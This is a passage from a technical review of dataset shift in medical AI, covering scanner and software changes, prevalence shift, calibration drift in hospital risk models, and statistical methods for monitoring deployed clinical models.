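A change in prevalence cannot explain the rise, because screening in these two services found cancer in 0.79% of women in both the earlier and the later data. Kelly and colleagues suggest new machines, stricter human readers and a different case mix as sources of drift. Stricter readers would widen the gap between the readers and the model, but they cannot raise the model's own recall rate.

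The machines are the most likely cause. In the earlier data, the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The two groups of women were imaged in the same period, so the difference is evidence of an effect of equipment rather than time. It supports the explanation for 2023 but doesn't prove it, because the women imaged on the newer machine may have differed in other ways.

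### The same patients, measured twice

A study can isolate the effect of new software by using the old and new versions on the same patients. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, did this with an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a breast lump is. They trained models on 1,288 patients measured with the original software and tested them on another 385 whom doctors had measured with both versions. The inputs were stiffness measurements and facts such as age, not whole images.

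The average of the first stiffness measurement, which is the speed at which a wave crosses the tissue, rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. The AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for logistic regression and from 0.872 to 0.934 for gradient boosting, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for MARS.

The gains are plausible because the manufacturer designed the new software to separate benign from malignant lumps better, and it can register stiffer tissue. A software update can therefore improve a model without retraining. It is unclear why MARS lost accuracy. The published calibration plots cover only the original software, so it is unknown whether the models began to overestimate risk when lumps seemed stiffer.

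Some updates stop a model from running at all. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms it developed. One maps nerve fibres in the brain, and its weekly runs dropped to zero after someone changed the description of a type of MRI scan. The hospital's software used that description to send scans to the algorithm.

Another algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck, and it often failed on images from new photon-counting CT scanners. An AUROC calculated from completed runs would not have counted these failures. Staff reported them one at a time, and each looked different. Only an annual review revealed that the scanners' larger images and thinner slices were responsible. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median time from 19 to 44 minutes. The clinic stopped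 sending it such images while developing a new model.

The model itself may also change from year to year. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that companies regularly update their approved mammography models. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes a comparison in which a newer version gave its highest score to more of the cancers found at screening, but not to more of those that appeared between screenings. If a hospital's recall rate jumps, it needs to check for updates to the AI model as well as to its scanners.

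### When only the prevalence changes

Researchers usually separate the effects of changing prevalence from those of changing equipment by resampling an archive of images. Godau and colleagues trained neural networks for 30 classification tasks on medical images, including X-rays, MRI scans, endoscopy images and microscope images. They examined three consequences of changing prevalence, using test sets in which the most common class was between one and ten times as frequent as the rarest.

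The first was calibration, which got steadily worse as the classes became more unequal. Temperature scaling could not fix this, because a change in prevalence moves the logits up or down. The researchers therefore added a second term:

new logits = old logits / t + b

They fitted the temperature t and the shifts b (one for each class) to old labelled images, weighting each class by its expected frequency at the new hospital divided by its old frequency. In effect, this combines temperature scaling with prior correction. The method kept the calibration error close to zero, even when the expected frequencies were slightly wrong.

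The second consequence was worse decisions. Most image classifiers choose the class with the highest predicted probability, which makes sense only if the probabilities are right. If every mistake counts equally, recalibration reduced the average penalty for mistakes by 25%. A threshold that the researchers had tuned on the old data no longer suited the new prevalence.

Finally, the scores that developers report became misleading. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has an F1 score of 0.84 when half the patients are ill. When there are ten healthy patients for every ill one, the score falls to 0.57, although the model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Across the 30 tasks, the F1 score changed by up to 0.46 without recalibration and up to 0.35 with it.

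Godau and colleagues recommend reporting the expected cost instead. With two classes, it is

π × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a missed case + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

A developer can put the new hospital's prevalence π into this formula and reuse the sensitivity and specificity from the old test. Few developers take such steps. Of 53 recent papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

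The experiments resample images by class, which guarantees that label shift holds, so they show what happens when it holds but not how often it does. The longer journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds that analysts can estimate the new prevalence accurately from unlabelled data. The earlier X-ray example shows how that estimate can fail when a hospital changes who is imaged.

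### Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that slightly raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies, but very few of the images show early cancer or its precursors (neoplasia). *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* reports on RARE25, a competition to detect these cases. The organisers gave the teams 3,095 training images, 158 of them with neoplasia, and tested the 11 final entries on 26,408 hidden images.

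The winning entry had an AUROC of 0.920. At a threshold that caught 90% of the neoplasia, its positive predictive value was 32%. But neoplasia appeared in 12% of the test images, far more than in practice. When the organisers resampled the images so that there were 100 normal ones for each with neoplasia, the winner's positive predictive value fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every correct one, and no team reached 4%.

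The change in prevalence explains almost all of the fall. A positive predictive value of 32% on the full test set implies that the model flagged about 27% of normal images. At the same false alarm rate, the positive predictive value drops to about 3.3% when there are 100 normal images for each one with neoplasia. To get back above 30%, the model would have to flag only about 2% of normal images while still detecting 90% of the neoplasia.

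The winning team adjusted its probabilities with the method of Godau and colleagues, but recalibration cannot close this gap. With correct probabilities, doctors would know that a flagged image has a 3.5% chance of showing neoplasia, but they would still get just as many false alarms at the same sensitivity.

In the competition, one of the leading teams also had a drop in performance that prevalence cannot explain, from an average AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation to 0.771 on a separate development set. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals, while the organisers drew the validation and test images from 12 centres. Some training images also contained compression artefacts that the test images lacked. Overfitting probably contributed too, because there were so few training examples of neoplasia. All the images came from the same type of endoscope and the test did not follow any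 hospital through time, so this is evidence about moving between hospitals rather than about ageing.

### Telling a new scanner from a new prevalence

A sudden rise in flagged scans could come from more disease or a different scanner, and the two causes need conflicting corrections. In the bell curve example, if 1% of women have cancer, the model flags 13.3% of all women after the upgrade. An analyst who assumed label shift would estimate that 14% now had cancer. Prior correction would then raise every woman's predicted risk, even though the scores were already too high.

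*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents a method that adjusts a model to a new scanner without labels. The method assumes that disease prevalence is roughly unchanged, so it may correct the model wrongly if prevalence has shifted. Its developers advise against using it when the cause of a shift is unknown.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to find the cause without labels. Their method compares new images with a reference set from the period when the model worked well:

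1. Test whether the model's predictions differ between the two sets. Separately, test whether general features of the images differ. The features come from a second neural network that learned to describe images without any disease labels.
2. If either test finds a difference, estimate the new prevalence from the model's predictions.
3. Resample the reference set to match that prevalence and compare the features again. If the difference has gone, conclude that only the prevalence changed.
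4. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the predictions again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, conclude that prevalence changed as well.

The method needs to test both the model's predictions and trained image features because each test misses some changes. With 250 mammography examinations, testing the predictions alone detected 25% of changes in scanner, while tests of the features detected at least 80%. For changes in prevalence, the test of predictions was much more sensitive, and the tests of features detected fewer than half.

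In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, the method correctly identified 95% of changes in prevalence with 1,000 new images. It identified 89% of scanner changes with 500 images (or 250 mammography examinations). When both prevalence and scanner had changed, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images, although this varied from 75% to 100% between datasets and types of change.

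These figures come from artificial shifts. The researchers varied the share of each scanner, sex or diagnosis in samples from existing archives, so they knew whether a shift was present and could repeat each test 200 times. In a hospital, changes would be gradual and overlapping. A hospital would also get false alarms in about 5% of checks when nothing had changed, or two or three a year with weekly checks.

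The second step also has a weakness. The paper defines prevalence shift as leaving P(Y|X) unchanged, but its estimate of the new prevalence assumes, as label shift does, that P(X|Y) is unchanged. A new scanner breaks that assumption, so the estimate could be badly wrong, as in the bell curve example, and the method might report a change in prevalence that never happened.

The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new population, since both change the images. The researchers suggest adding records of patients' ages and the equipment used. Because the method uses no labels, it would not detect a change in how radiologists define a disease if the images stayed the same.

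### Calibration across scanners and hospitals

The largest comparison of calibration methods for image classifiers also concerns differences between places and devices. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four were medical: breast density on mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from two US archives, retinal photographs from several countries, and tissue slides with different stains. The other four included everyday photographs and images from wildlife cameras.

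Models adapted from foundation models (large networks already trained on huge image collections) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Averaging the predictions of several models also helped in both cases, especially when the researchers calibrated each model first. Elaborate calibration methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily better than simple ones.

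For single models, the most effective step was adding a few pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for calibration. This probably helps because it makes the model less confident in general, and neural networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar images.

The drawback was often worse calibration on images like those in the training data. A hospital about to replace its scanners might accept that, but one whose equipment and patients stay the same would get less accurate risk estimates every day in return for protection against a change that may be years away.

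## How much performance is lost, and does calibration fail first?

Whether a model needs such protection depends on how much performance it is likely to lose. An analyst can measure the loss by comparing an old model's current performance with its performance in the year of its training data, or with a new model's performance on the same current patients.

The insurance claims of Ji and colleagues allow both comparisons. A model trained on 2019 data to predict a first headache diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.638 on the 2019 patients and 0.616 on the 2020 patients. A new model reached 0.634 on the 2020 patients. The old model had therefore lost 0.022 compared with its own past, but only 0.018 compared with the new model. The other 0.004 arose because headaches were slightly harder to predict in 2020, even with that year's data. In general,

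fall since training = gap to a new model + change in how predictable the outcome is

The last term can account for the whole fall in performance, as when the patients in the earlier example became older. It can also be negative, as with colonoscopies, which were easier to predict in 2020.

A doctor who relies on a model needs to know how much its performance has dropped, while a developer deciding whether to retrain it needs to know how much better a new model would perform. For calibration, the two comparisons usually give similar results, because the ideal intercept and slope never change and a well-fitted new model comes close to both.

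### A thousand prediction tasks

Ji and colleagues compared the previous year's model with a new one for 242 outcomes, using data from 2015 to 2020. They tested both models on the current year's patients for each outcome and year, which made 1,010 tasks. They counted a task as shifted if the new model's AUROC was more than 0.01 higher and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

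| Outcomes | Tasks before 2020 | Shifted | Tasks in 2020 | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnoses | 200 | 2 (1%) | 100 | 33 (33%) |
| Procedures | 168 | 2 (1%) | 42 | 10 (24%) |
| Abnormal laboratory results | 400 | 32 (8%) | 100 | 19 (19%) |
| All | 768 | 36 (5%) | 242 | 62 (26%) |

Ninety-eight tasks (9.7%) had shifted, 62 of them in 2020. Before the pandemic, a one-year-old model was clearly worse than a new one in only about one task in 20, and nearly all of these tasks involved laboratory results. Ten of those 32 laboratory tasks involved kidney function results whose codes changed when laboratories adopted a new formula.

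The researchers then repeated the scan, comparing each old model with its own performance a year earlier. This flagged 72 tasks, but only 37 were among the original 98. One of the other 35 was predicting a slow blood-clotting result in 2018. The 2017 model's AUROC fell that year, but a new model did no better, so retraining would not have helped. A study's estimate of how often models deteriorate therefore depends heavily on which comparison it uses.

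The 9.7% could understate the problem for models used for longer than a year, because the old models in the scan were all one year old and small yearly losses can add up. The scan also measured only AUROC, so it would have missed a loss of calibration.

### The search for affected subgroups

Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of the tasks had shifted in at least one subgroup of patients. They searched for these subgroups automatically:

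1. Train one model on last year's data and another on this year's.
2. For each of this year's patients, record whether the new model's prediction was closer to the actual outcome.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the answer from the patient's features and outcome.
4. Apply the tree to patients held out from training, and compare the two models' AUROCs within the group it selects.

The difficulty lies in the third step, which lets the tree use the outcome. Suppose two models are equally good and nothing has shifted. They give these risks to four patients:

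| Patient | Outcome | Old model | New model | New model closer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill | 30% | 40% | yes |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 30% | no |
| 3 | Healthy | 35% | 25% | yes |
| 4 | Healthy | 25% | 35% | no |

Both models rank the ill patient above the healthy one in three of the four pairs, so each has an AUROC of 0.75. But the search would select patients 1 and 3, and for those two the new model has an AUROC of 1 and the old model 0.

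The same happens in larger groups. If the tree selects perfectly, the new model gives every ill patient in the group a higher risk than the old model does, and every healthy patient a lower one. The new model then correctly ranks every pair of ill and healthy patients that the old model ranks correctly, and probably some others. Testing on held-out patients does not prevent this, because the tree uses their outcomes too. For the five most common diagnoses, the trees identified which model's prediction was closer to the outcome with an average AUROC of 0.96.

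The researchers checked that the models differed by more than chance. For one outcome, training in self-care, the predictions of the 2015 and 2016 models differed more than those of two models trained on different samples from 2016. However, the two 2016 models shared two thirds of their training patients, which would have made them more alike. A stronger check would be to run the whole search on two models from the same year and count how many "shifted" subgroups it found.

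The result also depends on the method used in the third step. For the five most common diagnoses, decision trees and gradient boosting each found 14 shifted subgroups, while logistic regression and random forests found none. Ji and colleagues chose decision trees because that method found the most subgroups.

The search itself may therefore account for much of the 93.0%, although losses in particular groups can be real. A hospital also could not use such subgroups to warn doctors, because it would need to know a patient's outcome to assign the patient to one. Groups defined only by features, such as age or an existing disease, would avoid both problems.

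### Veterans' hospitals from 2003 to 2021

The best-known evidence that calibration can fail while a model still ranks patients well comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues trained seven models on admissions from 2003 to predict kidney injury in hospital, then tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

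Van Calster and colleagues found that the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model whose average prediction had stayed at 7.7% would have predicted 24% too many cases by the end. The patient population also aged, which probably pushed the predictions higher still.

Overprediction grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. A fall in incidence that lowered every patient's odds by the same factor would have affected all seven models about equally, so something else must have contributed. Davis and colleagues link the difference between models to changes in how strongly individual features were associated with kidney injury.

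Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared the same seven methods on deaths within 30 days of admission. Again, all of them kept their discrimination and lost calibration. The random forest, the neural network and a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients drifted less than most of the regressions. Davis found that these three methods were less sensitive to changes in case mix. In the cancer registries, by contrast, logistic regression deteriorated less than a neural network, but that study measured AUROC, not calibration.

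The Care Assessment Needs score, which is in national use, estimates the risk that a veteran will die or enter hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score each December for about 5.5 million veterans, using a logistic regression fitted to data from 2016. They treated the highest-scoring 10% as flagged.

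| December | Average predicted risk | Died or entered hospital | Positive predictive value of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

For three years the average prediction almost matched the outcome rate, and the researchers found no significant drift. The outcome then became rarer but the average prediction hardly changed, so by December 2020 it was about a quarter too high. The AUROC remained stable. Calibration was poor mainly among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, who are also the most likely to be offered extra care.

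The positive predictive value fell almost entirely because the outcome became rarer, although Kolla and colleagues treat the fall as performance drift. In both 2016 and 2020, the flag identified about 48% of the veterans who died or entered hospital. If that share had stayed exactly the same and the hospitals had still flagged a tenth of veterans, the fall in the outcome rate alone would have reduced the positive predictive value to 14.4%. When the researchers retrained the model without the features that had changed most, the drift was no smaller.

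The researchers attribute much of the change to the pandemic. That explanation fits December 2020 better than December 2019, because most of the 90 days after the earlier date had passed before COVID-19 disrupted US hospitals. Yet the outcome rate fell most in December 2019, from 3.9% to 3.1%. A change in data quality or in who was admitted to hospital may have contributed; the researchers mention both as general possibilities.

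### Two German hospitals with little loss

Loss of calibration does not always lead to worse decisions. In the German study by Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but AUROC stayed stable, even during the pandemic. The largest fall in AUROC between the first and last test years was 0.014, for delirium at the community hospital.

To find out whether the calibration shifts mattered, the researchers calculated the net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones:

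net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

Here N is the number of patients and p is the alert threshold. The study found no significant difference between years at the thresholds doctors would use.

One reason is that the calibration curves at the community hospital departed from the ideal mainly at high predicted risks, well above the thresholds of 2.4% for delirium and 2.7% for sepsis. A patient with an actual risk of 40% would trigger an alert whether the model predicted 40% or 60%. Patients with such high predicted risks are also rare, which may explain why the expected calibration error did not clearly rise over the years.

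The low thresholds also mean that the formula gives false alarms little weight. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of patients with a sepsis alert at this hospital rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 53 more patients per 1,000. Even if all the extra alerts were false, they would reduce the net benefit only as much as missing 1.5 cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients. Nurses who had to answer those alerts might give false alarms more weight.

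The results may also somewhat overstate the models' performance. The researchers evaluated each prediction at the end of the hospital stay, when the record contained the most information, because discharge codes do not show when a condition began. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, which developed the models.

### Why ranking can survive

If the slope b in the calibration regression is positive, patients with higher predictions also have higher observed risks, whatever the intercept a. A rarer disease, safer surgery or less complete recording can change the intercept with little effect on how patients rank by risk, as happened with EuroSCORE.

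The slope b is different, because a lower slope usually comes with a lower AUROC. Suppose the logits of the predicted risks follow a bell curve among patients with the outcome and another among those without it, both with standard deviation σ. Then

AUROC = Φ(bσ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The intercept does not appear in the formula. The table starts from a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.82 and changes one thing at a time.

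| Change | Spread σ | Slope b | AUROC | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1 | 0.82 | Correct |
| Everyone's odds fall by 30% | 1.29 | 1 | 0.82 | Too high |
| Features become less informative | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.74 | Too extreme |
| Patients become more alike | 1.00 | 1 | 0.76 | Correct |

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from published validations that calibration is usually more vulnerable than ranking. This makes sense if the overall frequency of outcomes often changes, as it did among the veterans and in British heart surgery.

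Calibration might also seem to fail first only because its failure can be easier to detect. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the outcome, the 95% margin of error due to chance is about 20% for the ratio of observed to predicted cases and about 0.05 for the AUROC. An analyst would probably notice that a model predicted 130 cases when only 100 occurred, but could easily miss a fall in its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.79.

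### Four systems in daily use

The most direct evidence on whether calibration fails first comes from Kopanitsa's study, published in July 2026, of four models in use at a large healthcare organisation. The models and their alert thresholds stayed the same throughout the 18 to 24 months of observation. The table gives each measure before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

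| System and outcome | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 | 8.7–9.1% |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 | 6.4–7.0% |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 | 14.2–14.8% |
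| D: adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 | 11.5–12.0% |

In systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the AUROC had fallen by only 0.01. Kopanitsa calls this "silent calibration failure", because a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed it late. By the last phase, the calibration intercept in system A was −0.36, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 7%, if we ignore the change in slope.

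It is less clear whether the slope worsened before the AUROC did. The slope fell by an average of 0.14 across the four systems in the first nine months. By the formula above, if the spread of predictions stayed the same, this would lower an AUROC of 0.83 by about 0.04, to 0.79. The measured fall in AUROC was close to that, at 0.03. The slope and the AUROC may therefore have worsened together, with the loss looking larger on the slope's scale. The early change in the intercept is better evidence that calibration failed first.

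Some of the early loss may have come from moving the models into daily use rather than from time passing. A laboratory result available in an old record may still be pending when a live model makes its prediction. In systems A and B, the inputs that were increasingly missing included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

Kopanitsa compared the calibration slope over time with measures of missing data, late data and patient characteristics. In system A, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late data, but only −0.18 for prevalence and −0.05 for demographics. Across the systems, measures of missing and late data explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, depending on which system the analysis left out. Measures of patient characteristics explained 5% to 7%.

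However, the study was unlikely to find a large effect of prevalence, because prevalence barely changed in any system. In system A, moving from the lowest prevalence to the highest would change the intercept by only about 0.05, far less than the fall of 0.38. Label shift also leaves the slope at 1, so the slope was a poor measure of its effects. In the veterans' hospitals, the outcome rate did fall, and this was strongly linked to overprediction.

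The steady prevalence suggests that the predictions had changed. If about 9% of patients still needed intensive care, system A's average prediction must have risen to about 12% to produce such an intercept. That fits a change in the recorded inputs, although sicker patients who received better care could have the same effect.

The link with missing and late data is also only a correlation. Missing data increased while the slope declined, and any two quantities with steady trends will appear correlated. Kopanitsa's main model included time as a variable, and the analysis checked whether changes in the data came before losses of performance, but neither rules out a common cause. A stronger test would compare calibration in the same weeks between patients with complete and incomplete records. All four systems belonged to one organisation, whose problems with data supply may not be typical.

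### When ranking fails too

System D is an exception to the pattern. Its AUROC fell the most of the four, by 0.07, but its slope stayed closest to 1. By the formula, the fall in slope alone would have lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to about 0.82, but it fell to 0.79. The predictions must also have become more alike. This could happen if software failed to extract measurements from some scans and the model used average values instead. Kopanitsa reports incomplete extraction, and changes in feature availability had the strongest association with this system's calibration.

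Sudden changes in record-keeping can damage ranking much more. In the Boston intensive care data, new item numbers accounted for most of a random forest's 0.29 drop in AUROC, and a sepsis model elsewhere lost 0.090. In such cases, a hospital has no reason to expect calibration to fail before ranking does.

Ranking can also worsen gradually. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) used the records of 1.1 million patients in England to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. They refitted three established risk scores, including QRISK3, and compared them with random forests and BEHRT, a neural network that processes a patient's medical history in order. They trained the models on patients whose follow-up began by 2000 and tested them on patients from each year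 up to 2010.

Every model's AUROC fell as the time gap widened, more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. AUROC fell more for BEHRT and the random forests than for the established scores, but BEHRT remained the best model throughout. Most features had changed little, with population stability indices below 0.1, so Li and colleagues suspect the link between features and disease had changed.

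Calibration also worsened, most for heart failure, the only one of the three diseases whose incidence changed substantially. This supports the idea that changes in incidence mainly harm calibration, but how the researchers chose patients complicates the comparison. They kept anyone who developed the disease within five years, but excluded people whose records ended before then without a diagnosis. For heart failure, this removed about two thirds of the patients and inflated the apparent risk. If the share of patients with short records varied from year to year, some of the change in incidence could be artificial.

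Li and colleagues also ran a more realistic test that allowed for label lag. They retrained the models every year, left five years for outcomes to become known, and tested them on the following year's patients. AUROC now varied by less than 2% between test years, but calibration hardly improved.

They explain that retraining can correct a changed link between features and disease but not a changed incidence. This is too strong as a general rule, because a model fitted only to recent patients would learn the recent incidence. Their retrained models could learn little about it because each was trained on all the records since 1985. Another year of patients barely changed the average incidence in the training data, and the newest patients had entered the study more than five years before the test.

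## How can a hospital find out which change harmed its model?

A hospital whose model seems to be failing needs to know whether the inputs have changed, whether performance has fallen, and what caused the fall. Inputs can change without performance falling, as at the Perth emergency department, where the mix of presenting complaints changed substantially while the AUROC rose. When Medicare stopped paying for inpatient consultations, a model that predicted them got worse, even though heart failure, one of its main predictors, was about as common as before.

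Staff can compare inputs as soon as patients arrive, but they can't measure performance until they know the outcomes. That takes a few hours for a model that predicts admission from the emergency department, two weeks for the Toronto model that predicted death, and five years for many cancer models. In the meantime, a change in the inputs may be the only warning.

### Comparing old and new inputs

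The simplest warning signs are counts of missing and late values, which increased as calibration worsened in Kopanitsa's study. For the recorded values themselves, many hospitals and researchers use the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a feature into bins and compares each bin's share of the old patients, o, with its share of the new ones, n:

PSI = Σ (n − o) × ln(n / o)

By convention, a value below 0.1 is considered stable and a value above 0.25 indicates a substantial shift. The table shows an example with three age groups.

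| Age | Training data | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 50 to 69 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 70 or over | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| PSI | | 0.07 | 0.28 |

After one year, the youngest group contributes −0.10 × ln(0.75) = 0.029, the middle group contributes 0, and the oldest group contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041. The total of 0.07 counts as stable, even though the share of patients aged 70 or over has risen by half.

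The cut-offs are also the same for any number of patients. If nothing has changed and the old data are plentiful, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (number of bins − 1) / (number of new patients). A clinic that sees 50 patients a month and uses ten bins would average about 0.18 even without any change.

The PSI covers one feature at a time, so it misses changes in how features combine. Suppose 20% of patients have diabetes and 20% have kidney disease, and these shares stay the same. If the share of patients with both diseases rises from 4% to 20%, the PSI of each feature is still zero.

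A domain classifier can detect such a change. The analyst trains a second model to tell old records from new ones and measures its AUROC on held-out records. A value of 0.5 means that the model found no difference. In the earlier example, the share of patients aged 65 or over grew from 30% to 50%. A classifier given only whether each patient was 65 or over would reach 0.60. The Perth researchers' classifier, which used all their features, reached 0.70.

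However, a trivial difference between old and new records can produce a very high AUROC. If a new record system gives heart rate a new item number, the classifier can separate the two perfectly, even if the prediction model does not use heart rate.

Other tests measure the distance between two distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0.10 after one year in the table above. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average of each function in a family of functions of the features and uses the largest difference. Dolin and colleagues recommend MMD for data with many features, but warn that the analyst must choose a suitable family of functions and that such tests can have little power on such data.

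With enough patients, even a change too small to matter can be statistically significant. If a region has 100,000 patients in each period, a rise in the share aged 70 or over from 20.0% to 20.5% is significant, although its PSI is only 0.0002 and it would hardly affect any model.

A hospital can ignore irrelevant changes by comparing the model's outputs instead of its inputs. The Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues did this, then used patients' outcomes to identify harmful shifts, such as the cuts in two blood tests described earlier. A hospital could compare outputs immediately and check outcomes after two weeks. Comparing outputs can miss changes in several inputs that cancel out and leave the distribution of outputs the same.

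Roschewitz's method for images tests both the model's outputs and general image features. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes another system, CheXstray, which combines scan details, predicted probabilities and image features into a single drift score. A single score is easy to follow, but staff have to examine its components to learn what changed.

None of these tests can detect a change that affects only P(Y|X). If a new treatment halves the risk of death for patients with the same recorded features, the model's inputs and outputs stay the same.

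### Testing calibration as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes become available, a hospital can update a test of calibration after every patient. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, and the hospital wants to know whether the true risk has fallen to 7%. The test works as follows:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each patient without the outcome, multiply the score by 0.93/0.90, or 1.033.
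3. For each patient with the outcome, multiply it by 0.07/0.10, or 0.7.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the true risk is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.033 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1. The score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the hospital checks it. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. If the risk has fallen to 7%, the score reaches 20 after about 540 patients on average.

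This test is slow to detect a change that comes after a long period of good calibration. After 1,000 patients with a true risk of 10%, the score would typically be about 0.002. If the risk then fell to 7%, the alarm would come about 1,650 patients later.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The chart will eventually give a false alarm, so the hospital sets the limit according to how many false alarms it can tolerate. With a limit of 10,000, at least 10,000 patients would pass between false alarms on average, and the chart would detect the fall to 7% after about 1,500 patients. Researchers have also used CUSUM charts to monitor the inputs of medical AI.

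A chart of average calibration doesn't show errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for young patients and too low for old ones. It also doesn't show what caused an alarm. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In the last year of a four-year evaluation, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the predictions. This could mean that the model was losing calibration or that the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions.

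The guarantees also depend on assumptions that real data may violate. The calculation above treats patients as independent, but patients in the same flu outbreak are not. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested sequential methods on forecasts from outside medicine. Detectors designed to limit false alarms raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. The paper recommends publishing how often a detector raises an alarm on data without a problem. It also found that the automatic response to alarms caused the damage, so a hospital should be wary of letting alarms trigger changes to its model without review.

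### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should set the error rates of their monitoring in advance instead of relying on occasional manual checks. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If so, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ. If it has, the hospital looks for the patients affected.

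False alarms accumulate when a hospital tests repeatedly. If nothing has changed, a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Testing 100 features every month would produce about five false alarms a month. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real changes harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues prefer methods that limit the share of alarms that are false and let the hospital add new tests over time.

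Their performance test starts from the assumption that the model is fine:

H₀: old performance − new performance ≤ τ

A test that finds no significant loss does not show that performance was sustained, although it is presented as useful for this purpose. With 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the outcome, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.025. If the tolerance is 0.02 and the AUROC has really fallen by 0.05, the test would raise an alarm only about a third of the time.

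A hospital could instead assume that the loss is at least τ unless the data show it is smaller. But with the same 1,000 patients, even a model that had lost no performance would pass this test only about a fifth of the time. The choice of test therefore matters less than the number of outcomes, and a small hospital may have to pool its data with other hospitals.

The order of the steps is also risky, because staff who test performance only after an alarm about the inputs will miss a new treatment or payment rule. Dolin and colleagues propose a separate test for changes in P(Y|X), but it requires outcomes and assumes that the features have not changed. They acknowledge that standard tests cannot examine P(Y|X) directly. Testing performance on a fixed schedule, whether or not the inputs change, would be safer.

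*Open questions and research gaps* points out that users may notice a failing tool before any monitor does. In Michigan, for example, nurses complained about the sepsis alerts.

### Dividing a loss between P(X) and P(Y|X)

Sometimes a hospital can find the cause with a simple comparison between groups of patients. A second Vanderbilt model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021, the figure jumped to 136. The hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among patients like those it was built for, the figure was only 22.

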